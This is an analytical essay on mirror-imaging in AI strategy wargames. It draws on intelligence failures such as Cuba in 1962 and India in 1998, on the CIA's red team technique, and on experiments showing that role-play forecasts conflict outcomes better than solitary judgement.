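# Mirror-imaging in AI strategy games: how faithfully players portray foreign governments and rival companies

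## What mirror-imaging is, and how intelligence agencies came to worry about it

In an AI strategy game, players act for governments and companies in an imagined near future where AI systems are growing more capable. Most such games take place in the United States or Britain, so the player for Beijing is often a Westerner, such as a civil servant, a researcher or an employee of a lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models). The organisers might announce that an American lab has automated most of its own research. The player for Beijing then has a few minutes to decide whether China will spend heavily on its own programme, try to steal the American model, propose talks or wait.

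The other players react to that choice. If Beijing speeds up AI development, the Americans have a reason to cut their safety testing short, and the game can turn into a race in which each side moves faster and accepts more risk for fear that the other will get there first. If Beijing proposes inspections, the game may end in a treaty. Either way, the participants leave with an impression of how China would behave, and the organisers may put the outcome in a report for officials. A conclusion about racing or cooperation can depend on one person's guess about a government they have never worked for and may know only from the news.

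Mirror-imaging, a term from intelligence analysis, is the mistake of assuming that another person, government or company has one's own values, information and way of reasoning. The best-known account is in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the CIA officer Richards Heuer. He describes how analysts who do not know what the other side is thinking fill the gap by supposing that it will do what the United States would do in its place. In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb. That was an American view of South Africa's interests, and Heuer argues that only the South African view mattered.

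The book collects articles that Heuer wrote for the CIA's own analysts between 1978 and 1986, and its advice is practical. One phrase should put an analyst on guard: "if I were running the Indian government". Heuer allows that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing better to go on, but then the analyst should put little confidence in the answer. (This is awkward for games. "If I were running the Chinese government" is exactly the sentence that the organisers ask a player to finish.)

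Around the time of Heuer's first articles, the British scholar Ken Booth was studying the same problem as a cultural one. In *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, Booth (1979) uses "ethnocentrism" for several related things: a group's feeling that it is at the centre of the world and superior to its neighbours; the habit, common among social scientists, of projecting one's own frame of reference onto other societies; and the inability to imagine the world from another nation's side. Projection is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. The feeling of superiority, which Booth describes as bringing a general suspicion of foreigners and their motives, leads more naturally to caricature: playing a rival as a stereotype, more hostile, uniform or single-minded than it is.

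Mirror-imaging can lead to the opposite error, caricature. The Strategy Bridge's *The Mote in Their Eye* (2022), an essay by the US Army officer Joe McGiffin, draws this connection from Booth's book. A strategist assumes that the enemy weighs costs and benefits much as he does. When the enemy does something that makes no sense on that assumption, the strategist keeps the assumption and decides that the enemy is irrational or got lucky.

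Both errors lower what this report calls role fidelity, meaning how closely a player's choices match those the represented party would make in the same situation. A Chinese official and an American one may well want the same thing on some question, and a player who then has them agree is still portraying them faithfully. Booth's remedy, which he calls cultural relativism, is to describe a society as its members see it. He thinks this takes difficult imaginative work, and that no observer completely sheds his own conditioning.

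### The parts of a role game

Most of these games are tabletop exercises, in which people discuss and respond to an unfolding scenario in assigned roles. Each player first receives a role brief, a written description of the goals, resources, limits and background of the party they will play. The blue team represents the sponsor's own side, and the red cell (called the "red team" in many sources, including the CIA documents discussed below) plays the adversary. The organisers form the white cell. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, defines the white cell's members only as coordinators or facilitators, but in a strategy game they have considerable power because they run the game and decide what results from the players' actions.

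A turn usually begins with the white cell describing the state of the world. The teams confer, may negotiate with one another, and submit their actions. The white cell then decides the result of each action by rule, dice or judgement, a step called adjudication, and describes the new state of the world to start the next turn.

Mirror-imaging can enter a game most obviously through the players, but also through the role brief and the white cell's rulings. Whoever wrote the brief has already decided what China wants and fears. The white cell relies on its own picture of the country when it rules that a Chinese crash programme succeeds, or that the leadership splits over it. An area expert, someone with specialist knowledge of the country's language, politics or armed forces, could help at any of these points, and a game with one expert has to choose where to put that person.

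Heuer recommended role play as a way to get a fresh look at a problem, but warned that it does not give the right answer. He thought that imagining how a foreign leader would react was not enough, and that people had to act the part, among others acting other parts, to loosen their habitual patterns of thought. Psychologists have since run experiments to test whether acting a part also helps people predict what the real party will do.

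### Cuba, September 1962

Intelligence agencies can check their estimates against what a foreign government eventually does, and then review their reasoning. Games about advanced AI can seldom be checked this way, because most of the situations in them have not happened.

In the summer of 1962, reports from Cuba showed a steep rise in Soviet deliveries of military supplies to Fidel Castro's government. On 19 September, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a formal joint judgement on what the deliveries meant, Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, published as the United States Intelligence Board's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming the island to deter an American attempt to overthrow Castro. The Soviets evidently knew that an offensive base might provoke the invasion they wanted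 to prevent, the agency heads reasoned, but might still be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles if they thought the United States would not respond militarily. Medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach much of the United States, would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. But deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had yet displayed, so the agency heads judged even a submarine base more likely.

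The Soviet missiles were already being shipped. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed their launch sites in Cuba, and the Cuban missile crisis followed.

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that had drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), published in the CIA's classified journal. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information about Cuba in the six months before the photographs. In hindsight, the CIA's inspector general found eight that could point to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three of those should have given anyone pause, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved the ground observers wrong. Lacking direct evidence, the estimators considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had acted in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about a Communist government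 in Cuba. They assumed that Moscow must be aware of that anger, and asked whether it would take such a risk in Cuba. Kent thought the record of Soviet policy strongly suggested that it would not.

Kent concluded from this that his office had misjudged the Soviets only because the Soviets had misjudged the United States. The United States reacted as the estimators had expected, and on 28 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, backed down. Kent wrote that events had in a way validated the mistaken estimate. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", he explained, and he argued that no method could predict exactly when an opponent was about to do something dramatically wrong.

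This argument has some force as a defence of the estimators' competence, but much less as a defence of their picture of Khrushchev, because it moves the error into a premise without removing it. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) re-examined Kent's article for the same journal and found no sign that anyone had tested the belief that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. The estimators imagined a Soviet decision-maker who was, as Smith puts it, "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor", and who also followed American public opinion. They assumed that Khrushchev had the same information about Washington as they did and weighed it the same way.

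According to Smith, Khrushchev believed that the Americans would not act if the missiles were already in working order when Washington found out about them. Smith also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis for the view that Khrushchev thought the United States aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. If so, Kent's estimators correctly saw that the Soviets feared an invasion but wrongly concluded that Khrushchev would not send missiles, when that fear was his motive for sending them. Kent comes close to admitting this when he grants that his office never went on to argue that the Soviets might see long-range missiles as a still stronger deterrent. His own guess in 1964, that Moscow had sensed American resolve softening, fits badly with a Khrushchev who expected an attack. CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), a long reconstruction of events from the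 Soviet side, describes Khrushchev changing his mind about how the Americans would probably respond during September and early October, the weeks in which the estimate came out.

John McCone, the CIA's director, correctly told a group of senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he held to that view despite Kent's opposition. Smith notes that scholars disagree over whether McCone's success holds any general lesson, and one correct hunch does not establish a method. But it does show that someone in Washington could conceive of the idea with the evidence then available. Smith makes the more modest proposal of writing down the assumption that Moscow knows how Americans feel, and asking how anyone knows it is true. That might have led the estimators to qualify their forecast, or led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly what it would not tolerate.

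Kent was well aware of the danger of mirror-imaging. He wrote that the first rule of estimating another person's behaviour is to see the world through that person's eyes, and he compared critics who urged this on him to people who tell pastry cooks about flour. His staff included experts who had spent their careers on the Soviet Union, and the estimate had passed through the usual eight or more stages of review, each with its own knowledgeable readers. None of this corrected the premise, presumably because the reviewers shared it.

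Kent did, after the fact, start asking where a Soviet leader's information came from. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, could hardly have missed the American mood. Kent speculated that Dobrynin may have reported it accurately and been ignored, because Kremlin leaders trusted stolen secrets over anything an ambassador could learn from newspapers and Congress. This is the most useful passage in the article for anyone playing a foreign government, because it shifts the question from what the leader wants to what the leader has been told, and by whom.

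Kent had no patience with role play. He recalled that one intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin and staffed it partly with former Communists. They soon became "spirited dialecticians" and gave Soviet problems impeccable Marxist solutions, which no actual Soviet leader would have taken seriously. The group had avoided mirror-imaging but produced a caricature instead. Kent's objection also applies to area experts and former insiders, because someone who knows how Communists think does not necessarily know how the few people in charge think.

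### India, May 1998

In the Cuban case analysts were mostly wrong about what information a rival had, whereas in 1998 they misjudged India's values and political habits. India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* records that American agencies had no advance knowledge of India's intention to test, although Indians had just elected a government committed to bringing nuclear weapons into service. "We did not get it right. Period", said the CIA's director, Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*.

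George Tenet had asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. Jeremiah presented his findings at a press conference on 2 June (transcript in CIA, 1998). The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had stated its nuclear intentions in its election platform, which was publicly available on the web. American analysts and policymakers read the platform as they would a Western one, as promises that politicians drop once in office. They also saw no reason for any government to give up the economic advantages it would lose by testing. Jeremiah called this the "everybody thinks like us" mindset. The BJP, he said, was dead serious. Its previous government had lasted 13 days and it now led a coalition of 14 parties, so it had a domestic political reason to act fast.

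Jeremiah attributed the surprise only partly to mindset. Asked how much was an American failure and how much an Indian success at keeping a secret, he answered, "About equal." Few people in the Indian government knew of the plan, and others told Washington in good faith that no test was coming. In 1995 and 1996 the United States had detected preparations and confronted India with the evidence, which probably averted a test but also showed the Indians what American satellites looked for. Clark (2021) describes how crews at Pokhran, the desert test range, then worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. Netting hid the shafts, one of which was code-named "White House", and scientists travelled in small groups under false identities. On the American side, one analyst regularly covered the subject.

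Even with a perfect understanding of the BJP's thinking, analysts might therefore have expected a test without knowing when it would happen. By Jeremiah's account, that understanding could have led intelligence agencies to assign more collection and more people to the problem once the party took office. To correct the mindset, he recommended systematically bringing in outsiders: people who had spent a good deal of time in India, including Indians, and contrarians who would look at the same evidence and try to reach a different conclusion. He doubted that better intelligence would have stopped the tests.

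### When the accusation itself misleads

In the Cuban and Indian cases, mirror-imaging led analysts to expect too little of a rival, but it can also lead them to expect too much when their own country is arming quickly. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the inflated American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces in the 1950s to this error. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had American preferences and industrial capabilities, and so expected it to build the forces that the United States would have built.

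By the time of the Indian tests, people had been using the charge of mirror-imaging to attack their opponents for more than twenty years. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a body of outside advisers, called for an independent check on the official estimates of Soviet strength. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, the board wanted to derail the arms control treaties then under negotiation. George H. W. Bush, who had just become director of central intelligence, authorised three panels. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another the air defences that American bombers would face, and the third the aims of the Soviet leaders. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, chaired the third panel, whose report is the one people mean by "Team B".

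That report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), treated mirror-imaging as perhaps the most serious flaw in the official view of Soviet aims. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a paper in the agency's files, summarises the complaint. The official estimates portrayed American and Soviet leaders as equally eager to prevent a nuclear war because both were appalled by the destruction it would cause. Team B thought this was true only of the American leaders. In the panel's view, the Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

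The question was reasonable, and the panel still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and holds that American assessments still contain some of the same mistakes. Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, which presents it as a step in the American retreat from the doctrine that neither side could sensibly plan to win a nuclear war.

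The panel did badly on claims that could later be checked. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was about 235. It also looked into whether the Soviets could detect American submarines by means other than sound. It found no such system in service, called the absence hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one unseen. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former US arms control official who later studied the declassified material, concluded that the panel's specific claims about weapons were almost all wrong. Team B had attacked the official forecasts as complacent, but a CIA review in 1989 found that those made between 1974 and 1986 had overstated how fast Moscow would modernise its strategic forces.

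The submarine example shows how the charge of mirror-imaging went wrong. An analyst who is told that the Soviets do not think as Americans do still has to decide how they do think. Team B assumed a rival that wanted superiority everywhere and hid what it had, so the panel counted even missing evidence in favour of that belief. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff, who found it unsurprising that a panel with ominous assumptions "came up with more ominous findings". The Senate Intelligence Committee similarly criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. It also complained that the panel spent much of its effort on old estimates when it had agreed to write alternatives to current ones, though it added that the official estimates did need improving. In 1964, Kent had described the temptation to write worst-case estimates, which protect the estimator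 from blame. The estimator adds up everything an adversary could do, without asking whether doing it would serve the adversary's larger objectives.

A player who has Beijing reject every offer can make the same mistake while believing they have avoided mirror-imaging. "The Chinese would never agree to that" may be an accurate judgment, but it may equally be a caricature, and only someone who knows China can tell which.

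### Red team analysis

In time the agencies wrote down a procedure. It appears under the name "red team analysis" in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of 2009 that teaches analysts structured techniques for questioning their own mindsets. The primer recommends it for forecasting how a foreign leader or group will behave, and names mirror-imaging as the danger. Analysts, it explains, tend to assume that a foreign leader will act "rationally", by which they mean as they would themselves. The work goes as follows:

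1. A manager assembles people who know the target's surroundings, personality and style of thinking. Command of the language is not enough. The primer also wants people who have lived in the culture, share the target's ethnic background or have worked in a similar setting.
2. The team separates itself from the analysts who produce the ordinary assessment.
3. Its members put themselves in the adversary's circumstances and react to events as the adversary would.
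4. They write out questions that the adversary would ask in the first person. How would I take this incoming report? What are my personal worries? Whose opinion would I seek?
5. They draft the papers that might circulate on the other side, in which the leader or group makes decisions, receives recommendations or lays out courses of action.

The fourth step is the most relevant to what went wrong over Cuba. A team that had asked in August 1962 how Khrushchev got his news from Washington, and which of it he trusted, would have reached Kent's questions about Dobrynin before the crisis instead of after it. The first step partly fixes a weakness in Kent's mock Kremlin, which had only a shared ideology, because the primer calls for knowledge of a particular person or group. The fix is only partial because few people know a closed leadership that well.

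Unlike other intelligence writing, the finished papers often take the form of memos to or from the foreign leader, leave out the usual caveats, and are rarely amended by other experts. According to the primer, this is acceptable because readers are expected to understand that the papers are meant to provoke thought and don't represent the agencies' agreed view. But people can easily forget this and remember a confident memo in Khrushchev's voice, or a vivid afternoon with a player for Beijing, as a forecast.

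According to the primer, finding and preparing qualified people takes significant time, and a team without a sophisticated understanding of the foreign group will not manage to think like it. Even a good team never fully escapes its own experience, but the technique can keep analysts from mirror-imaging without noticing. Parts of the US armed forces maintain standing red cells for this kind of work. An AI strategy game that gives the Beijing role to any available guest keeps the first-person reasoning but skips the first step, finding and preparing qualified people, which the primer treats as necessary for the rest.

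## Experiments on whether playing a role predicts what the real party does

The CIA's primer assumes that qualified people who put themselves in an adversary's place will forecast its behaviour better than analysts who do not. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested a similar assumption on real disputes whose outcomes they already knew. They compared three methods. In unaided judgement, a person reads about a dispute and picks the most likely outcome. In what they call role thinking, a person considers how the parties see the dispute before picking. In simulated interaction, several people each take one role and deal with one another until they reach a decision, which serves as the forecast.

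In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) collected forecasts of the decisions made in nine disputes from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students. Using role thinking, the naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for random guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same disputes, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

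These figures are discouraging for an analyst who works alone. Their implications are less clear for a player in an AI game, who has to imagine the government they represent but also negotiates with the other players.

### How the experiments worked

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six disputes, four of which came from Armstrong's earlier work. Most were commercial or domestic, such as a nurses' strike over a pay offer, an appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets, and Dutch artists' fight with their government over financial support. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one case in which nobody had played the other side and added three: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover fight between two American telephone companies, and a quarrel between Iraq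 and Syria in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both armies were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two governments to talks.

For the new cases, Green changed the names and other details. Syria, for instance, became "Midistan". He asked participants whether they recognised the dispute and threw out the answers of anyone who identified it correctly. For each dispute, everyone chose from the same list of three to six possible decisions.

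The researchers recruited mostly university students because they were available. Each player read and adopted a role before reading about the dispute. The players then met their group, in character and wearing name badges, and could improvise as long as they stayed true to the description. In the nurses' dispute, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. If the parties had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule Green took from the employment law of the time. Most groups needed an hour or less. At the end, the players marked the option closest to what their group had decided or, if time had run out, what they thought it would have decided.

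In Green's own sessions, the people who gave unaided judgements had more information than any single player, since they read the role descriptions for every party. Their forecasts were still much less accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight disputes in the 2005 paper.

| Dispute | Guessing | Novices, unaided | Game theorists | Novices, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
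| Artists against government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

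The interacting novices did best in every row. In the second column, only 5% of 60 unaided forecasts about the Dutch artists were right, while random guessing among the six options would have got 17%. People who merely lacked information would have scattered their answers and done about as well as chance. To do this badly, they must have shared a wrong expectation, in this case that the government would not give in to the artists' demands. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have helped, just as more reviewers did not help Kent's estimate on Cuba.

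Using more role-plays of the same dispute improved the predictions. A single group of players was right 62% of the time, but if Green took the most common decision among all the groups that played a dispute, it was correct for seven of the eight disputes. The exception was again the artists' dispute, in which most groups reached a compromise close to the real decision but not identical to it.

### Experts and novices

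Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices playing roles. The 23 game theorists in the combined data did no better than students using their own judgement. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time and the rest 29%. Spending longer on a forecast did not improve accuracy.

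Green and Armstrong's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real disputes. Experts who relied on their own judgement were about as accurate as guesswork. They beat chance when they worked in a structured way from similar past conflicts, but were still less accurate than the student role-players. This suggests that experts are more useful as sources of precedents than for sensing what the other side will do.

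Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent, but Green's evidence on this is thin. For the steel investment, he gave the chairman's role in eight groups to students who had come forward as natural leaders, and the finance or planning roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups made the correct decision, as did five of the nine groups with random casting. For the nurses' strike, he also found ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Their two groups talked for an hour and a half, longer than most student groups had taken to settle, without reaching an agreement. When Green stopped them and asked what would have happened, both named the real outcome. Two groups are far too few to compare with the students, who were usually right as well.

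These experiments show that general expertise in strategy adds little, which is a useful warning for anyone who fills the Beijing seat in an AI game with a senior person from Washington. The experts knew about game theory, conflict or naval affairs, but none of them could have used knowledge of the actual parties, because Green had hidden who the parties were. Even a specialist on Syria would not have known to apply that knowledge to "Midistan". The experiments therefore don't show whether an AI game can do without area experts, such as someone who has studied the Chinese Communist Party for thirty years.

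### Objections to the role-play results

Green raises most of the objections himself. Eight disputes are a small sample, although he calculates that role-playing would have beaten the game theorists on all eight by luck only about four times in a thousand. He picked cases on which information was easy to find, and cannot show that they represent conflicts in general. They may also have been unusually hard to analyse, so he separated the four disputes that the game theorists found easiest from the four they found hardest. Role-playing cut the error by nearly half in both sets.

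The fixed lists are a more serious problem, because Green compiled most of them after the dispute was over. Whoever draws up a list with the outcome in mind has already told the players that the true answer is one of a handful of possibilities, and in the summer of 1962 an official list of Soviet options might have left out ballistic missiles altogether or put them last. Even with hindsight the lists fitted imperfectly. Green asked five people to read what had really happened and rate each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight disputes, most of them thought that no option fully matched the facts. (The ranking of the methods survived this looser scoring. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.)

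Two people, Green and Armstrong, produced nearly all of this evidence. Armstrong supplied much of the data for the 2002 paper, *Assessing Game Theory*, and published a favourable comment on it. Three years later, Green found no other research comparing the accuracy of these methods. Because the result is so large and the procedure is easy to run, the result deserves testing by independent researchers.

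### Imagining another mind, and asking

Psychologists have tested perspective-taking by people working alone much more thoroughly. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better when told to take that person's perspective. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and fake smiles, and predicting a stranger's or a spouse's opinions. Control groups did the same tasks without the instruction. In a survey of 336 people, about two thirds expected the instruction to improve accuracy.

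Instructing participants to take the other person's perspective slightly reduced their accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation over all 25 experiments (d = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). The instruction had no reliable effect on confidence, which fell a little in the early experiments and rose a little in the later ones, where participants knew more about the other person. People predicting a partner's views were far too confident whether or not they had received the instruction.

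The most important result for role games is that taking another's perspective tended to reduce egocentrism, the tendency to assume that others think as oneself does, but did not make people's judgments more accurate. In the terms used here, they did less mirror-imaging without gaining any role fidelity. Eyal and her colleagues point out that this can do harm when two people are alike. In an older study of married couples, participants would have predicted their spouses' tastes better by assuming they matched their own. An organiser who tells players to "stop thinking like an American" should expect the same problem, because the players still have to invent another way of thinking.

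In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. A control group used any strategy they liked, some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The control group got 4.9 answers exactly right on average, and those who imagined their partner's day got about 4. Those who could ask about all 20 statements got 8.6. Those who could ask about only half the statements improved on that half and did no better than the control group on the rest. Predictors in every condition greatly overestimated their scores, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who had not, so they did not seem to realise how much asking had helped.

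The statements in this test were deliberately unrelated, and a government's positions are presumably more closely connected than one person's views on police powers and a year in Paris. Even so, the result is a reason to ask Chinese officials and scholars specific questions while writing a role brief, and to be wary of inferring their views on questions they weren't asked. Asking also has limits, as Eyal and colleagues acknowledge. People may lie or, like many Indian officials in 1998, not know the answer.

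### When considering a rival makes people take more

Imagining the other side's view can also change how the person imagining it behaves. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied groups that had to share a limited resource. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half the participants said how much it would be fair for them to take, while the others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. Those who considered the others first judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves, but they took more than the other participants did.

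Epley and his colleagues call this reactive egoism. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, attribute it to cynicism about competitors. When people consider a competitor's thinking, they expect the competitor to take whatever they can, so they try to take it first. Eyal and colleagues note that in a related series of competitive negotiations, people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be.

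The direction of the effect seems to depend on the setting. MindBlog (2013) reprints the abstract of later experiments in which perspective-taking encouraged helpful impulses among people who were cooperating, but led competitors to behave unethically to protect themselves from exploitation. Eyal and colleagues also cite work in which it improved negotiation results for both sides, where a purely selfish approach would have hurt them.

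In a hypothetical AI game, the organisers present the scenario as a race and ask the American players to consider how things look from Beijing. The players conclude that Beijing must be planning to pull ahead, so they cut their safety testing. The player for Beijing reasons the same way about Washington. Both sides have made an honest effort to understand the other but arrived at a caricature, and the organisers record that the two countries raced. If the scenario had opened with the two governments already discussing inspections, the same people might have agreed to a treaty.

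Real officials may be just as prone to reactive egoism. If American policymakers who think hard about China end up expecting the worst and act on it, an American player who does the same is portraying them faithfully. Reactive egoism distorts a game only if the scenario makes the players feel more like competitors than the real officials do. The experiments have not measured that for governments. Their participants were dividing resources within a group, with no staff to challenge their assumptions and no past dealings with the other side to correct them.

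### Why interaction might succeed where imagination fails

To predict how the nurses' strike will unfold, a lone forecaster has to use one set of instincts to guess what the union will demand, how management will answer, how the union will react, and what each side will settle for once the mediator steps in. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), found that people estimate another's view by starting from their own and adjusting it step by step. Time pressure made people more egocentric, and rewards for accuracy made them less so. If the forecaster stops adjusting too early, the guess stays close to their own view, and every later guess builds on it.

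Each role-player represents only one party. A student playing a union negotiator has only the union's interests to look after, and soon starts to see the facts from the union's side. Green describes an experiment in which people learned which side's lawyer they would play in a legal dispute, then read identical material about it. Each group's estimate of a fair judgement favoured its own client. This bias helps a simulation because the real lawyers have it too, though it would distort a neutral forecast.

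The student then makes a demand, and somebody refuses it. No one has to foresee the refusal or imagine how irritating it will be, and the next offer responds to something that has actually happened. When time runs out, the group has to decide. The forecast comes from the whole exchange, and no participant needs to have understood the other side.

One experiment by Eyal and colleagues supports this last point. In a 20-minute performance review, 101 business students played either a partner in a firm or a manager hoping for promotion. Afterwards the students guessed how their counterparts rated the manager and the chances of promotion. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the counterparts' real answers (0.10 to 0.30 in the control group), and even more weakly among students told to adopt the other's perspective. Talking to someone in a role evidently does not reveal much of what they think.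 If simulated interaction works, it probably works by reproducing how two parties push each other towards a decision.

Armstrong's explanation is that forecasts improve as the method becomes more realistic, and Green agrees. Neither has shown which feature of role-play improves the forecasts, since it differs from solitary judgement in the number of people, the division of roles, the conversation and the pressure to finish. A case that Green later dropped offers one hint. Its players were all directors of the same drug company, deciding what to do about one of its products. Game theorists were right 84% of the time, role-players 76% and unaided judges only 34%. The game theorists did best in this case, where there was no opponent to respond, but arguing among colleagues still seems to have helped the role-players. A Beijing team of four people who have to agree with one another may be more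 lifelike than a single player who decides alone.

However, interaction between players cannot supply a fact that none of them knows. American officials who acted out the Cuban decision in August 1962 would have shared Kent's mistaken premise.

### From nurses to AI

Of these experiments, the dispute between Iraq and Syria most resembles an AI strategy game. Nine of the ten role-plays predicted the outcome correctly, but so did six of the eight game theorists and half of the unaided novices. With numbers that small, the role-players' lead over the game theorists could easily be luck. The students did not know which countries they were playing, so they had no stereotypes or knowledge of Iraqis or Syrians to draw on. They seem to have got the answer from the situation itself: one country needed water, its neighbour controlled the dam and a mediator was offering a way out. Where circumstances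 leave governments so little choice, mirror-imaging does hardly any harm. But in Cuba and India, the outcome depended on what one leader believed and what one party had promised. Nobody knows which kind of situation a contest over advanced AI would be.

The players in Green's studies also had unusually good briefs. The union's chief negotiator read the description of the nurses' strike and found it fair, and the three people at the centre of the pay-grade dispute commented on drafts. Most of the players were students acting as managers, employees and union members, in workplaces fairly familiar to them. Someone writing a brief for a player portraying the Chinese leadership cannot ask those leaders to correct it, and a Western player has no comparable experience to fill the gaps.

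Even with those advantages, a single role-play was wrong almost two times in five, and the good results came from combining ten or more runs of each dispute. A one-day AI game that is run once, with one person playing Beijing, gives its sponsor only one result. It also involves many decisions instead of one, and the players' choices and the white cell's rulings build on each other over several turns, so an unlikely move in the first hour can affect everything after it.

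Some role-playing results can't be scored because there is no real outcome to compare them with. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes senior American officers who acted out the bombing of North Vietnam during the war and found that not bombing would bring better results than either limited or full-scale bombing. The administration ignored them. The article presents this as a success for role-playing, and the officers may well have been right, but the United States did bomb, so their prediction about not bombing was never tested. Most AI games also lack a real outcome for comparison. Because their players can choose any action, they also have no equivalent of Green's 28% to show how well guessing would have done.

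Without scores, organisers tend to judge a game by whether it seemed plausible, which is a poor guide. In 1999 executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of the generating companies in a newly divided market. Their behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what they believed would happen that they ignored it. One of their managers later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". The white cell in an AI game can make the same mistake during play by ruling that a surprising Chinese move would fail or that Beijing would never attempt it.

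Organisers could test some of this by including a decision that a real government has to make within the next few months, such as its reply to a new export restriction. They could write down the options beforehand, run the scene with ten separate groups, and compare the groups' choices with what the government does. Green called for more research on disputes that are still unresolved. Organisers could also give half the groups a version with invented country names. If the players representing "Midistan" offer inspections and those representing "China" refuse them, with otherwise identical briefs, the players are reacting to the name.

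## Americans playing China in defence wargames

Players in American defence wargames know whom they are portraying, unlike the students in Green's experiments, who were not supposed to. Some of these players have spent their careers studying China's armed forces. If knowledge of a rival is enough to prevent mirror-imaging, it should do so in these games.

### The professional red cell

Ian Sullivan, a civilian intelligence officer at the US Army's training command, played in twelve wargames over five years for the Army, the Navy, the joint staff and the regional commands. In nine of them he was the "Red commander", who leads the enemy's side. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a team of specialists from military and civilian intelligence agencies. They start from what the agencies know about the enemy's weapons, its doctrine, and how it has used its forces in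 regional conflicts and in training. They turn this into a campaign plan and carry it out against opponents who are trying to beat them. They can't learn from intelligence reports how a foreign general will react when the Americans do something unexpected, so much of what Red does depends on judgement.

In one game the blue team assembled the largest American landing force since Okinawa in 1945. The red team fired from long range, mainly at the amphibious assault ships, which can land troops on an open beach. The transports carrying Army units had to go on alone, and they could unload only in a working port. Red's choice of target depended on knowing how an American landing works.

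Sullivan considers this knowledge of Blue part of the job. Red players play the same scenarios repeatedly, while many Blue players are testing their plans for the first time. He quotes General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that a red team that had studied the United States for twenty years "just ran rings around us" in one game.

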